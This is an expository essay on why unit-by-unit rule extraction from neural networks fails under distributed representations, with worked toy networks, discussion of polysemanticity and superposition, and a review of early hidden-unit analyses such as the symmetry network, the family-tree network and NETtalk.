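# Distributed representations and the failure of unit-by-unit rule extraction

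## Hidden units, if-then rules and distributed representations

Rule extraction is a branch of machine learning that tries to restate what a trained neural network computes as a set of if-then rules. It developed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when networks predicted more accurately than other learning methods on some tasks, but nobody could tell from their parameters how they reached an answer. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons for wanting to know, including that users of a medical program need grounds for trusting its diagnoses and that a network may have picked up a regularity in the data that no scientist had noticed.

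Many early rule-extraction methods derived a rule for each unit inside the network and then combined the rules. This worked poorly when a unit did not stand for anything a person could name, often because the network used a distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over several units and one unit may take part in several patterns.

### Units, weights and layers

A feed-forward network consists of layers of simple units. The input layer holds the features of a case, such as a 1 for "fever" or a 0 for "no fever". The output layer holds the network's answer. The hidden units, which recent papers call neurons, lie between these two layers. Every unit has an activity, usually a number between 0 and 1, and every connection has a weight. An active unit raises the activity of the next unit if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

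To find a unit's activity, the network multiplies each incoming activity by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant that belongs to the unit, the bias:

net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + bias

The logistic function then squeezes the net input into the range from 0 to 1:

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input))

A net input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a net input of 5 gives 0.993 and a net input of −5 gives 0.007. The curve is a softened switch that flips at zero. (Some authors subtract the bias instead of adding it, which only reverses its sign.)

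Without hidden units, a network can separate its classes only by a flat boundary in the space of inputs. Hidden units combine the inputs into new quantities, which Craven calls "derived features", and the output units work from those. The usual training method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight and bias a little in the direction that reduces the error. Because it measures error only at the output units, it does not favour hidden units that match concepts people have words for.

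### Reading a rule from one unit

Craven illustrates the basic step with a single unit that has five inputs, x1 to x5, each on (1) or off (0). The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. For simplicity, the unit is on when its net input is above zero and off otherwise.

Input x1 alone contributes 6, too little to overcome the −9. With x1 and x2 both on, the net input is 1 and the unit is on, unless x5 is on as well and drags the sum down to −3. Working through the remaining cases in this way yields three rules:

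- If x1 and x2 and x3, then the unit is on.
- If x1 and x2 and not x5, then the unit is on.
- If x1 and x3 and not x5, then the unit is on.

A rule is valid if it holds for every value of the inputs it leaves out. In the rule "x1 and x2 and not x5", the named inputs give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The omitted inputs, x3 and x4, can add between 0 and 4, so the net input never falls below 1. The rule is also as general as it can be. Without "not x5", for example, the net input could lie anywhere between −3 and 5, so the unit would no longer be guaranteed to be on. Input x4 appears in no rule because its weight is 0.

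A computer can do this search mechanically. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe the simplest version, which tries single inputs, then pairs, then larger sets, and then discards any rule that a shorter one covers. The signs of the weights reduce the number of rules to test. Since x1 has a positive weight, it can only help to turn the unit on, so "not x1" never needs testing. x5 has a negative weight, so it can enter a rule only as "not x5". Each input is then either present in one fixed form or absent, so n inputs give 2ⁿ candidate rules instead of 3ⁿ. For twenty inputs, that is about a million instead of 3.5 billion. The number still doubles with each additional input, so practical programs limit the length or number of rules.

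### Joining the rules, or going round the units

A rule for one unit explains a network only if it can be connected to the network's output. In another of Craven's illustrations, five inputs, x1 to x5, feed three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, which feed one output. The output is on if any of the hidden units is on. Unit h1 is on if x1 and x2 are on, h2 if x2, x3 and x4 are on, and h3 if x5 is on. Substituting these rules into the output's rule gives a rule that mentions only the inputs. The output is on if x1 and x2 are on, or if x2, x3 and x4 are on, or if x5 is on.

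The local, or decompositional, approach takes a network apart into single units, writes one or more rules for each, and combines the rules. Alexander and Mozer wrote that they wanted symbolic rules "on a unit-by-unit basis".

A global (or pedagogical) method relates the inputs directly to the outputs without naming the hidden units. Saito and Nakano published an early example in 1988. Their program proposes a rule and tests it on the whole network. It switches on only the inputs that the rule requires to be on and records the network's answer. Then it also switches on the inputs that the rule requires to be off, and accepts the rule if the answer changes from yes to no. Craven points out that the program can accept a rule that is too general if the true rule forbids three inputs and the search considers only two prohibitions at a time. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks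 with Distributed Representations* also uses a global method, with a stricter test.

Global methods ignore the hidden units, which makes their search larger. An input can raise the activation of one hidden unit and lower that of another, so the sign of a single weight no longer determines whether the input counts for or against the answer, and the search must again consider all 3ⁿ candidates. According to Craven, local methods usually require less computation but apply to fewer kinds of network.

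### Fidelity and comprehensibility

Extracted rules can succeed or fail separately on fidelity, which is how often they give the same answer as the network, and on comprehensibility, which is how easily a person can understand them. Researchers of the period distinguished the two. The web page *Understanding the data*, which draws on a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, lists both among the qualities on which extraction methods differ.

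Craven's single unit shows that rules with equal fidelity can differ in how easy they are to read. Eight of the 32 possible settings of its five inputs turn it on. Eight rules of five conditions each would cover those settings, and so do the three rules above. A single rule also covers them: the unit is on if x1 is on and at least two of the conditions "x2", "x3" and "not x5" hold. (Towell and Shavlik built their method around such "at least" conditions, which they call M-of-N rules.) All three versions have perfect fidelity.

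The terms in a rule also have to mean something, because Craven asks for descriptions that experts in the problem's own field can follow. "If h4 and not h7, then disease" is short, but an expert can't follow it without knowing what hidden units h4 and h7 represent.

### What the local approach takes for granted

Local methods assume that every unit is nearly on or nearly off. If Craven's unit has a logistic activation instead of a threshold, its activity is 0.99 when x1, x2 and x3 are on, but 0.73 when only x1 and x2 are on. The rules count both as "on". If an output unit receives this activity through a weight of 10 and has a bias of −8, its net input is 1.9 in the first case and −0.7 in the second. The network therefore gives different answers in the two cases, while the combined rules give the same answer.

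Towell and Shavlik regard the assumption that units are either on or off as mild, because a steeper logistic curve pushes activations closer to 0 or 1. If the net input is multiplied by 5, for example, a unit with a net input of 1 has an activation of 0.99 instead of 0.73. Craven is less comfortable with the assumption. He writes that hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate activations, and that a network choosing among many classes often picks the most active output whether or not that output is "on". Changing the curve to suit the extraction method also changes what the network is likely to learn, so the rules may describe a different network from the one that predicted best.

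The local approach also needs each unit to stand for something a person can name. Towell and Shavlik build a network from rules written by experts. They turn each term in the rules into a unit, which takes the term's name, and assume that training does not much change what the unit means. An ordinary network starts from random weights, so its hidden units have no names to preserve. Craven writes that the assumption of locally meaningful hidden units is often not valid, and he counts Alexander and Mozer's method among those that depend on it.

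The combined rules must also be readable. If an output unit requires three hidden units to be on, and each of these has three rules, substitution can produce 27 combinations. Keeping the hidden units in the rules avoids this, but then the reader needs a meaningful name for each one. Craven adds that the rule sets of local methods tend to grow with the number of units, even when the extra units don't make the network's function more complicated.

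When hidden units are not simply on or off, rules that assume they are have lower fidelity, and comparing the rules' answers with the network's will reveal the problem. Fidelity need not fall at all when individual units lose their nameable meaning. One can construct a network in which none of the per-unit rules is informative even though every one is correct.

### Local and distributed codes

Whether a hidden unit can be named after one concept depends on how the network represents concepts. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguish local representations, which use one unit for each thing represented, from distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many things. They grant that a local code is easier to understand, because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge,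 and that a dedicated unit gives the theorist a "handle" on what the parts stand for, but they argue for the distributed code because of what a network can do with it.

One argument for distributed representations is that they help a network generalize. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local code, this changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit. In a distributed code, the patterns for the two apes share many units, so strengthening the connections from the chimpanzee pattern to "likes onions" also makes the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the connections from the units that all apes share, so that only the units specific to chimpanzees still support "likes onions". A distributed code can also represent a new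 concept as a new pattern over existing units, whereas a local code needs a spare unit.

The other part is economy, for which Hinton and colleagues offer a geometrical argument. In their example, a network has to record the position of a dot in a square. The local solution divides the square into small separate zones with one unit each. A hundred units make a ten-by-ten grid, so a dot that travels straight across passes through ten distinguishable positions. In the distributed solution, each unit covers a large circle, and the circles are scattered at random and overlap. The code changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a circle. The path cuts every circle whose centre lies within one radius of it, so the number of distinguishable positions grows with the number of units and with the radius. With a hundred circles whose radius is a fifth of the square's side, a path through the middle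 meets about forty circles and crosses nearly seventy edges inside the square, so the units locate the dot several times more finely than the grid does, even though each one covers a much larger area.

Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. For a feature with k dimensions and n units whose zones have radius r, they find

accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

so that in six dimensions doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. The scheme has limits, which they spell out. If several dots lie close together, each circle contains more than one and the pattern no longer tells them apart, so coarse coding works only when features are sparse. And because neighbouring positions switch on nearly the same units, they tend to have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network.

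The same idea works for separate items, rather than positions, if a set of items replaces the circle. In the chapter's example, a network reads a word and must produce its meaning as a list of semantic features. Each middle unit is active for a set of words and signals to every semantic feature in any of their meanings. A semantic feature comes on only if all the active middle units signal to it. The units that "cat" switches on also signal to features of other words, but only the features of "cat" receive a signal from every one of these units.

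Wrong features can slip through by chance. If a proportion p of words has a given feature, each middle unit covers w words and each word switches on u middle units, the probability of a false feature is

f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

When p is 1 per cent, w is 200 and u is 100, the probability is about one in two million, and the network has half as many middle units as words.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this general type, with 20 middle units and 20 words, which reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. When they removed a middle unit, errors typically rose slightly on several words and no single word was lost, so a search for a "cat" unit would have found none. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those cases it produced exactly the meaning of some other word.

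### Spreading and mixing

The 1986 definition combines two properties that affect rule extraction differently: spreading, where many units can represent one concept, and mixing, now called polysemanticity, where one unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. Craven treats them separately when he explains why hidden units are hard to understand. Patterns across many units often encode the meaningful features, and each unit may contribute to many features. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar distinction in 1991 between "extended" representations, which use many units per item, and "superposed" ones, in which different items use the same units. He held that only superposition should be called "distributed", and that it comes in degrees.

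Spreading a concept across several units, even without mixing, makes per-unit rules redundant or incomplete. If five units each carry part of "fever", five rules describe fragments of one idea, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Mixing concepts within a unit undermines that unit's own rule, because no one word fits every case in which the unit is active.

Sharing a unit among many things does not always mix them in this harmful sense, so the 1986 definition is too broad for this purpose. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on how the older idea relates to superposition, illustrates this with codes for coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible objects. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each object. A code with one unit for each colour and one for each shape needs eight, and represents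 a green square by two active units. This second code is distributed by the 1986 definition, since every object involves more than one unit and the "green" unit helps to represent four objects. Olah calls this composition, and the rule for the "green" unit is still easy to read because those four objects are all green.

Four units are enough to give each of the sixteen objects a different, arbitrary on-off pattern, since four units have sixteen possible patterns. This is superposition in Olah's sense, which means storing more features than there are units. He argues that superposition competes with composition, and that a network cannot have the full benefit of both. The colour-and-shape code generalizes to new combinations, while the four-unit code uses fewer units. Each unit in the four-unit code is on for eight of the sixteen objects, so an exact rule for that unit is a list of eight coloured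 shapes that may share nothing except that they turn it on.

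## A small network whose units have correct but meaningless rules

Small networks make it easy to see how exact but uninformative rules, like those of the four-unit code for coloured shapes, affect an explanation of the output. The weights of the three example networks here were calculated rather than trained, so the examples show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

### Exact rules with no unit for either concept

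The first network labels photographs. Input p is 1 if the photo shows a dog and 0 if it does not, and input q is 1 if the photo dates from night-time. Output P gives the label "dog" and output Q the label "night", so the outputs only have to copy the inputs. Three hidden units lie in between. Every unit is on when its net input is above zero, and the net inputs are:

- h1: p + q − 0.5
- h2: p − q − 0.5
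- h3: q − p − 0.5
- P: h1 − h3 − 0.5
- Q: h1 − h2 − 0.5

Reading the units one at a time, as Craven does with his five-input unit, gives five statements:

- h1 is on if p or q.
- h2 is on if p and not q.
- h3 is on if q and not p.
- P is on if h1 and not h3.
- Q is on if h1 and not h2.

The network has only four possible inputs, so a table can cover all of them.

| Photo | p | q | h1 | h2 | h3 | P | Q |
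|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog by day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| night, no dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog at night | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the five statements holds in every row, so the rules have perfect fidelity. But none of the three hidden columns matches the column for p or the column for q, so the network has no "dog" unit and no "night" unit. Taken literally, the rules assign the label "dog" because the photo shows a dog or was taken at night, and is not a night photo without a dog. This is true, but it is not a useful explanation of the label.

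Substitution removes the meaningless rules. Putting the rules for h1 and h3 into the rule for P gives "(p or q) and not (q and not p)", which is the same as "(p or q) and (p or not q)". This expands to four combinations: p and p, p and not q, q and p, q and not q. The last is impossible and the first covers the other two, which leaves "P is on if p". The same steps reduce the rule for Q to "Q is on if q". Substitution therefore gives the full relation between input and output, but the rule becomes readable only once the hidden units have dropped out of it. A global method would have produced the same rule without analysing the hidden units.

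The example favors the local approach because the inputs already have names, so a person can at least put "dog by day" into words. In a trained network, the inputs may be pixels or measurements, and p and q may be concepts that the network learns on its own. The rule for h2 would then be a long condition on raw inputs that mentions neither "dog" nor "night". Thrun writes that individual hidden units in a distributed code typically do not represent clear, logical entities. According to *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, almost every extraction method nevertheless assumed that training leaves the meaning of units roughly unchanged.

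Two plain copies of p and q would be enough for the outputs so far, but a network might use these odd units if it had a further output, R, that should be on when exactly one of the two concepts is present. No single threshold unit can compute R from p and q. A unit with weights a and b and bias c would need a + c > 0 and b + c > 0 to be on for p alone and for q alone, and c ≤ 0 to be off when neither is present. Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + 2c > 0, so a + b + c > −c ≥ 0. The unit would then also be on when both concepts are present, when it should be off. A single threshold unit can, however, compute R from the example's hidden units by being on if h2 or h3 is on.

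Hinton and colleagues run into the same obstacle with dots in a plane. If one group of units records horizontal position and another records vertical position, no choice of weights lets a response unit detect each of two particular dots without also responding to a dot that combines the horizontal position of one with the vertical position of the other. They solve this by adding units for combinations of values, and h2 and h3 are such units. Computing "p and not q" therefore makes sense for a hidden unit if the network has an output R, but it is puzzling to a reader who has asked only about P.

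### Graded units that lose a concept when rounded

In the second network the hidden units have no threshold. They pass on their net input as it is, and there are only two of them:

h1 = (p + q) / √2

h2 = (p − q) / √2

A local method has to decide when such a unit counts as on. The table uses a cut at 0.5.

| Photo | p | q | h1 | h2 | h1 after the cut | h2 after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
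| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| dog by day | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | on | on |
| night, no dog | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | on | off |
| dog at night | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | on | off |

After the cut, the last two rows, a night photo with a dog and a night photo without one, have the same code, so p can no longer be recovered from it. The concept q still can, since it is present exactly when h1 is on and h2 is off.

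Now let output P have the net input (h1 + h2)/√2 − 0.5. The network computes this from the graded values and is right in all four cases. A local method treats h1 and h2 as 0 or 1, so either one alone contributes 0.71, enough to overcome the −0.5. The method therefore writes "P is on if h1 or h2", which becomes "P is on if p or q" after substitution. For a night photo without a dog, the rule gives the label "dog" and the network does not. Fidelity falls to three cases out of four, and no other rule based on the same on/off codes could raise it, because any such rule must give the same answer for the last two rows.

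Moving the cuts does not help either. The values of h1 are 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, so any cut between them puts three of the four photos on the same side. One cut on h2 can split those three into at most two groups, so at least two photos share an on/off code, even though the graded values of h1 and h2 together identify every photo.

Allowing each hidden unit more states than on and off would solve this part of the problem. Craven describes a method by Setiono and Liu (1995) that groups each hidden unit's activities on the training data and treats each group as a separate state. They then retrain the network to make up for the rounding. With three states for each unit, a correct rule exists: P is on if h1 is at 1.41, or if h1 and h2 are both at 0.71. The rule has perfect fidelity again, but it still contains nothing that a person would recognise as a dog.

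A different combination of the units does. Adding the two formulas cancels q, and subtracting them cancels p:

(h1 + h2) / √2 = p

(h1 − h2) / √2 = q

The activities of the two units are the coordinates of a point in a plane, the layer's activation space. The four photos form a square standing on one corner. Moving along one side of the square changes only p, and moving along the neighbouring side changes only q. The direction of such a side is a feature direction. Turning the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them aligns them with the sides, so the coordinates become p and q themselves, each exactly 0 or 1. The cut at 0.5 destroyed p because it was made before this turn, and it does no harm if made afterwards.

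Olah considers this kind of code "distributed" only in a trivial sense, because it is a rotated version of a code that nobody would call distributed, and rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. He adds that binary neurons cannot have such a code, which fits the failure of every pair of cuts above. "Trivial" is a fair description for someone who can rotate the axes, but the same rotation is enough to make the rules false when a method writes one on/off rule per unit.

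*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether anything would lead a network to rotate its concepts away from its units. In a layer like the one above, nothing favours either choice, because the next layer can undo any rotation. Most hidden layers apply a curve such as the logistic function to each unit separately, which distinguishes the units' axes from other directions and somewhat favours aligning concepts with them. This effect weakens when concepts are rare. If p and q each occur in one case in a hundred, independently, they occur together in one case in ten thousand, so confusing them then adds very little to the training error. The essay suggests that other influences in training, such as random noise, may then outweigh the effect.

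The essay also contains a case in which mixed units are the sensible solution. A network that has to multiply two numbers can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

with some hidden units working on x + y and others on x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find a unit that responds when either of them is large and might take it for a jumble of two concepts. The author concedes that x + y and x − y are arguably the natural features of this task. That matters for the photographs as well. Calling h1 a mixture presupposes that "dog" and "night" are the right concepts, and the evidence for this lies in the outputs, which use (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h1 − h2)/√2.

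### One concept carried by seven units

The third network has seven hidden units, h1 to h7, each a fallible dog detector. One might respond to ears, another to fur. The output is on when at least four of the seven are on. A threshold unit does this with seven weights of 1 and a bias of −3.5.

Spreading a concept in this way can reduce errors. If each detector is wrong in 10 per cent of photos, and their mistakes are independent, four or more are wrong at once in about 0.27 per cent of photos. Real detectors tend to make some of their mistakes together, so the true gain would be smaller. Craven cites Weigend (1994) for the observation that trained networks often do something similar, using a large set of hidden units to represent a smaller set of derived features.

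A rule made only of "and" conditions has to list four particular units, such as h1 and h2 and h3 and h4. Seven units contain 35 groups of four, so the output needs 35 rules with 140 conditions in total. All 35 are needed, because when exactly four units are on, only the rule for those four applies. "At least eight of fifteen" takes 6,435 rules, and "at least eleven of twenty-one" takes 352,716. Replacing each detector with its three rules would turn the 35 rules into 2,835 before any simplification.

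Every rule in this list is correct, and every term in it has a name, but a person could not see from the 35 rules that the network computes a majority vote. Shortening the list reduces its fidelity. Dropping one rule makes the answer wrong for only one of the 128 possible settings of the seven units, but dropping a second makes it wrong for another. Craven complains that most extraction methods of his time gave the user no control over this trade-off between length and fidelity.

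The better remedy is a richer rule language. In Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N form, the whole list becomes one rule: the output is on if at least 4 of {h1, …, h7} are on. Such a rule treats its conditions as interchangeable, so it describes a unit exactly only if the unit's incoming weights are equal, or close enough to equal. Some researchers trained networks to have such weights. In a method by Blasig (1994) that Craven describes, an extra term in the training error pushes weights towards −6, 0 or 6 and biases towards odd multiples of 3. The vote would then have seven weights of 6 and a bias of −21. Four active units would give a net input of 3 and an activity of about 0.95, while three would give −3 and about 0.05. The rule can be read directly from the weights.

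### Spreading without mixing, and mixing without spreading

The seven detectors spread a concept without mixing it with another. Each unit responds only to dogs, so a reader can give all seven the same name. The smallest version has three units, with h1 = p, h2 = p and h3 = q. According to the LibreTexts account of van Gelder's "extended" representations, spreading also explains why distributed codes resist damage, a property connectionist researchers valued. If one of the seven detectors fails, the other six can usually still produce a majority.

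Mixing without spreading takes only one unit. Let

h = p + 2q

so that the activity is 0 for neither concept, 1 for a dog by day, 2 for night without a dog and 3 for a dog at night. Both concepts depend on this unit and no other unit carries either of them, so losing it means losing both. As long as the activity stays graded, all four cases remain distinct. Rounding it to on or off leaves two codes for four cases.

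Hinton and colleagues assume on/off units in their analysis of coarse coding. They add in a footnote that similar arguments apply to units with several activity levels, as long as the levels are not arbitrarily precise, because otherwise a single activity level could hold an infinite amount of information. Ten concepts in one unit would need 1,024 distinguishable levels, and each further concept doubles the number. The LessWrong essay mentions mathematical constructions that pack information into the binary digits of a number in this way. Its author thinks they are too contrived, and require too much numerical precision, for training to produce them.

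In the rotated pair of units, (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, each concept affects two units and each unit responds to two concepts, so the pair has both properties. Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code for coloured shapes also has both. It represents green by the joint activity of units A and B, each of which also takes part in other colours. Neither unit can be labelled "green" on its own, but a rule about the pair is clear. A network with h1 = p and h2 = q has neither property. All four combinations are therefore possible, so finding that a concept involves several units does not establish that any of those units is mixed.

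### Which failure needs which repair

The rule "dog if dog or night" is false, the rule "dog or night, and not night without a dog" is unreadable, and the set of 35 rules for a majority vote is too large. A fidelity test catches only the false rule, and only if it includes a night photo without a dog. Counting conditions catches only the oversized set. The unreadable rule passes both checks, so someone who knows the subject has to read it to see that it makes no sense.

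A better rule language fixes the oversized rule set but does little to fix the other two failures. In the first network, the condition for P can become "at least 2 of {h1, not h3}", which is no clearer than the original condition. In the second network, no rule language can recover p from the on/off codes.

Correcting the false rule requires graded values. Keeping either three levels per unit or the exact activities is enough to make the rule true, but the units remain just as hard to name. Changing the axes then solves the naming problem, but this also requires graded values. If the cut at 0.5 gives two photos the same code, they become the same point in activation space, and no new set of axes can separate them.

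A change of axes also works for the first network, but a rotation is not enough. In every row of the truth table, h1 − h3 equals p and h1 − h2 equals q. These two directions meet at 60 degrees, so axes that follow both are not perpendicular, and a rotation keeps axes perpendicular. In the network with seven detectors, the useful direction is the sum h1 + h2 + … + h7, and the M-of-N rule is a threshold of 3.5 on that sum. An equal-weight M-of-N rule therefore already describes a direction, but only one in which every listed unit has the same weight.

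Changing the axes also has limits. The single unit p + 2q has only one axis, which can be stretched or reversed but not rotated. More generally, a layer that holds more concepts than it has units has too few perpendicular axes to give each concept its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines this case. The right axes can also be hard to find. Two units and two known concepts require only school algebra, but a large layer allows infinitely many rotations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a way to learn a rotation by training. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm with named variables that the network might be carrying out. Training then leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only a rotation of its activation space, to find separate subspaces that function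 as those variables. Earlier work of this type tested hand-picked alignments one at a time.

Having to name the variables in advance creates a risk of finding concepts that the network does not use. In the first network, a weighted sum of h1, h2 and h3, plus a constant, can reproduce any assignment of zeros and ones to the four hidden patterns. There is a direction for "dog", but there is also one for "exactly one of dog and night" (h2 + h3) and one for "dog at night" (h1 − h2 − h3). Finding a direction that matches a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the concept. Olah makes a similar observation about the code with one unit for each coloured shape. Adding up the units for red objects picks out everything red, but he does not think one should credit that code with a "red" feature. In the photo network, the output weights again provide better evidence. P adds h1 and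 subtracts h3, which is the "dog" direction, and no output uses the direction for "dog at night".

Sometimes a rule seems meaningless because the reader lacks the concept behind it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. It rises when the system gets warmer and also when two separated gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it combines unrelated things. The direction already tracks a single concept, and the researcher would need to learn more physics to understand the rule.

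## What researchers found when they inspected hidden units, 1986–1989

Backpropagation produced hidden units that nobody had designed, and from 1986 researchers examined their trained networks to see what those units did. Some drew diagrams of each unit's weights, and others recorded which inputs activated each unit. They mainly wanted to know whether training had found useful features, so a unit they couldn't describe was less of a problem for them than for the people who later wanted to extract rules.

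### Two units that detect symmetry

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network small enough to understand completely. It had six inputs, two hidden units and one output, which was supposed to be on when the last three inputs mirrored the first three. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible input patterns.

The first hidden unit's weights from the six inputs are 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Inputs at equal distances from the middle have equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern contributes zero and the unit's negative bias keeps it off. The second unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed. The sizes of the weights are close to the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which stops a mismatch in one pair of inputs from cancelling a mismatch in another.

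In units of 3.6, the left half of a pattern scores 4x1 − x2 + 2x3 and the right half scores 4x6 − x5 + 2x4. The first hidden unit is on when the left half scores higher, and the second is on when the right half does. Two halves have the same score only if they are mirror images, so both units are off only for symmetric patterns. If either unit is on, it turns the output off.

An exact list of "and" rules for the first unit has seven entries. The shortest is "x1 and not x6", and one of the longest is "x1 and x3 and x5 and not x2". A reader would struggle to find symmetry in that list, even though the unit does a single job that can be described in one line by comparing two scores. The rule language causes this problem, as it did with the majority vote of seven dog detectors.

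### Nationality, generation and branch of the family

The same researchers also trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same shape and twelve people each. Twelve relationships, such as "father" and "niece", connect the people, which gives 104 combinations of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network receives the first two terms and has to supply the third. For "Colin" and "has-aunt", it should switch on two outputs, because Colin has two aunts.

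The input layer has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. The person units connect to six hidden units, and the relationship units connect to another six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) calls this kind of input "neutral" because it makes every pair of people equally similar. Any similarity between people in the hidden layers must therefore come from training.

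Rumelhart and his co-authors drew the 24 weights into each of the six "person" units as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with larger rectangles for larger weights. Only one person input is ever on, so a unit's net input is that person's weight plus the bias. A reader can therefore work out the unit's activity for everyone in the two families from the diagram, without searching through combinations of inputs. The exact rule for such a unit is a list of people, and naming the unit means recognising what those people have in common.

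Researchers could interpret several of the hidden units. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. Most units other than unit 1 ignore nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same family position have very similar patterns. The inputs and outputs don't represent any of these features directly.

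The researchers had also adjusted the training to make the weights easier to read. After every weight change they shrank all the weights by 0.2 per cent, a procedure known as weight decay. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error then falls to about 5 per cent of its original size over the 1,500 passes of training. The weights that remain large are the ones that help reduce the error, so their size is a rough measure of their usefulness. This is an early case of changing how a network learns to make it easier to interpret.

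Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 combinations, and it answered the other four correctly. They attribute this to the features, since a fact about the English tree can carry over to the Italian one if both use the same code. However, four test cases are few, and nobody altered unit 2 to see whether the network would then confuse generations. The task also made the units easy to name, because the researchers had drawn the trees themselves and knew which distinctions mattered. Even so, in their paper they assign a role to only three of the network's thirty hidden units.

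The code for people is distributed in the 1986 sense but, like the code with separate units for colour and shape, it still has readable units. For example, the people who activate unit 1 share a nationality.

Rules that treat each unit as only "on" or "off" would still lose information here, because the trees contain three generations and a single two-valued unit cannot distinguish all three. Hinton mostly discusses units as if each one divided the people into two sets, but he adds in a footnote that intermediate activities blur the boundary. He regards the sharp division as a useful idealisation.

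### A division need not have a name

Hinton wanted such units because of what the rest of the network can do with them. Suppose one unit is active for old people, and another detects an old first person combined with a relationship between people of the same age, such as "has-husband". The second unit can then activate the feature "old" for the person in the answer. Hinton calls this a micro-inference. It helps to store many facts at once, which makes better use of a unit than reserving it for a single fact.

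Micro-inferences also let the network make sensible predictions about new people. If it has learned enough about Jane to represent her as old, it will predict an old man when completing "Jane has-husband". This works only if Jane's pattern contains the feature that the micro-inference uses. Many researchers of the time assigned random patterns to concepts because these were easier to analyse. Hinton objects that random patterns eliminate one of the most interesting properties of a distributed code, that similar concepts have similar patterns.

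Hinton then suggests that one can describe a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, without deciding whether the network understands what "old" means. Every unit divides the people into two subsets, and a good set of units makes divisions that help to express the regularities of the family trees. By this standard, a unit can be useful to the network even if nobody has a word for the people it groups together. Hinton also treats the sharing of units as an advantage of the code.

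### NETtalk and units with more than one job

English spelling is a harder test, because its regularities overlap and have many exceptions. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that takes in a window of seven letters and produces the sound of the middle one. The letters on either side help determine, for example, whether a "c" is hard or soft. The text then moves along by one letter.

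The network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed has 203 input units, 29 for each of the seven positions, with one unit on in each position. The inputs feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 outputs. Twenty-one outputs stand for articulatory features, such as voicing or vowel height, and the other five encode stress and syllable boundaries. This network had reached 95 per cent of phonemes (speech sounds) correct. On the 1,000 most common English words, a version without hidden units reached 82 per cent, and one with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent.

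Hidden units are worth naming only if they capture regularities of spelling rather than individual words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg argue that NETtalk cannot have just memorised its vocabulary, because its 18,629 weights, at four bits each, hold about 80,000 bits, while their dictionary of 20,012 words takes nearly two million. But the network they analysed had learned only 1,000 words, which in proportion would need about 100,000 bits. That is not far above its capacity, so the argument is weaker for this network than for one trained on the whole dictionary. The version with 120 hidden units provides better evidence, since it pronounced the full dictionary with 77 per cent accuracy after training on only the same 1,000 words.

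Sejnowski and Rosenberg displayed the activity of all 80 hidden units in NETtalk for each letter of each word. About 16 units (20 per cent) were highly active for a given letter, and most of the others were almost silent. The code was therefore neither local, with only a few units active, nor "holographic", a term of the period for a code in which every unit takes part to some extent.

Many units were highly active only for certain letters, certain sounds or certain letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter "c" pronounced as /k/. A few had a clear role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most "participated in more than one regularity". When Sejnowski and Rosenberg described the analysis again in a 1988 book chapter, *Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models*, they changed "a few" to "some" but still wrote that "most" units served more than one regularity.

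Neither text gives the number of correspondences per unit, but the share of active units allows a rough estimate. If an average letter strongly activates a fifth of the units, an average unit is strongly activated by a fifth of the letters the network reads. Sejnowski and Rosenberg counted 79 correspondences in their training words. If all were equally common, and each always had the same effect on a unit, a typical unit would respond strongly to about 16 of them. In fact their frequencies are very uneven, so the number for individual units could be far from 16.

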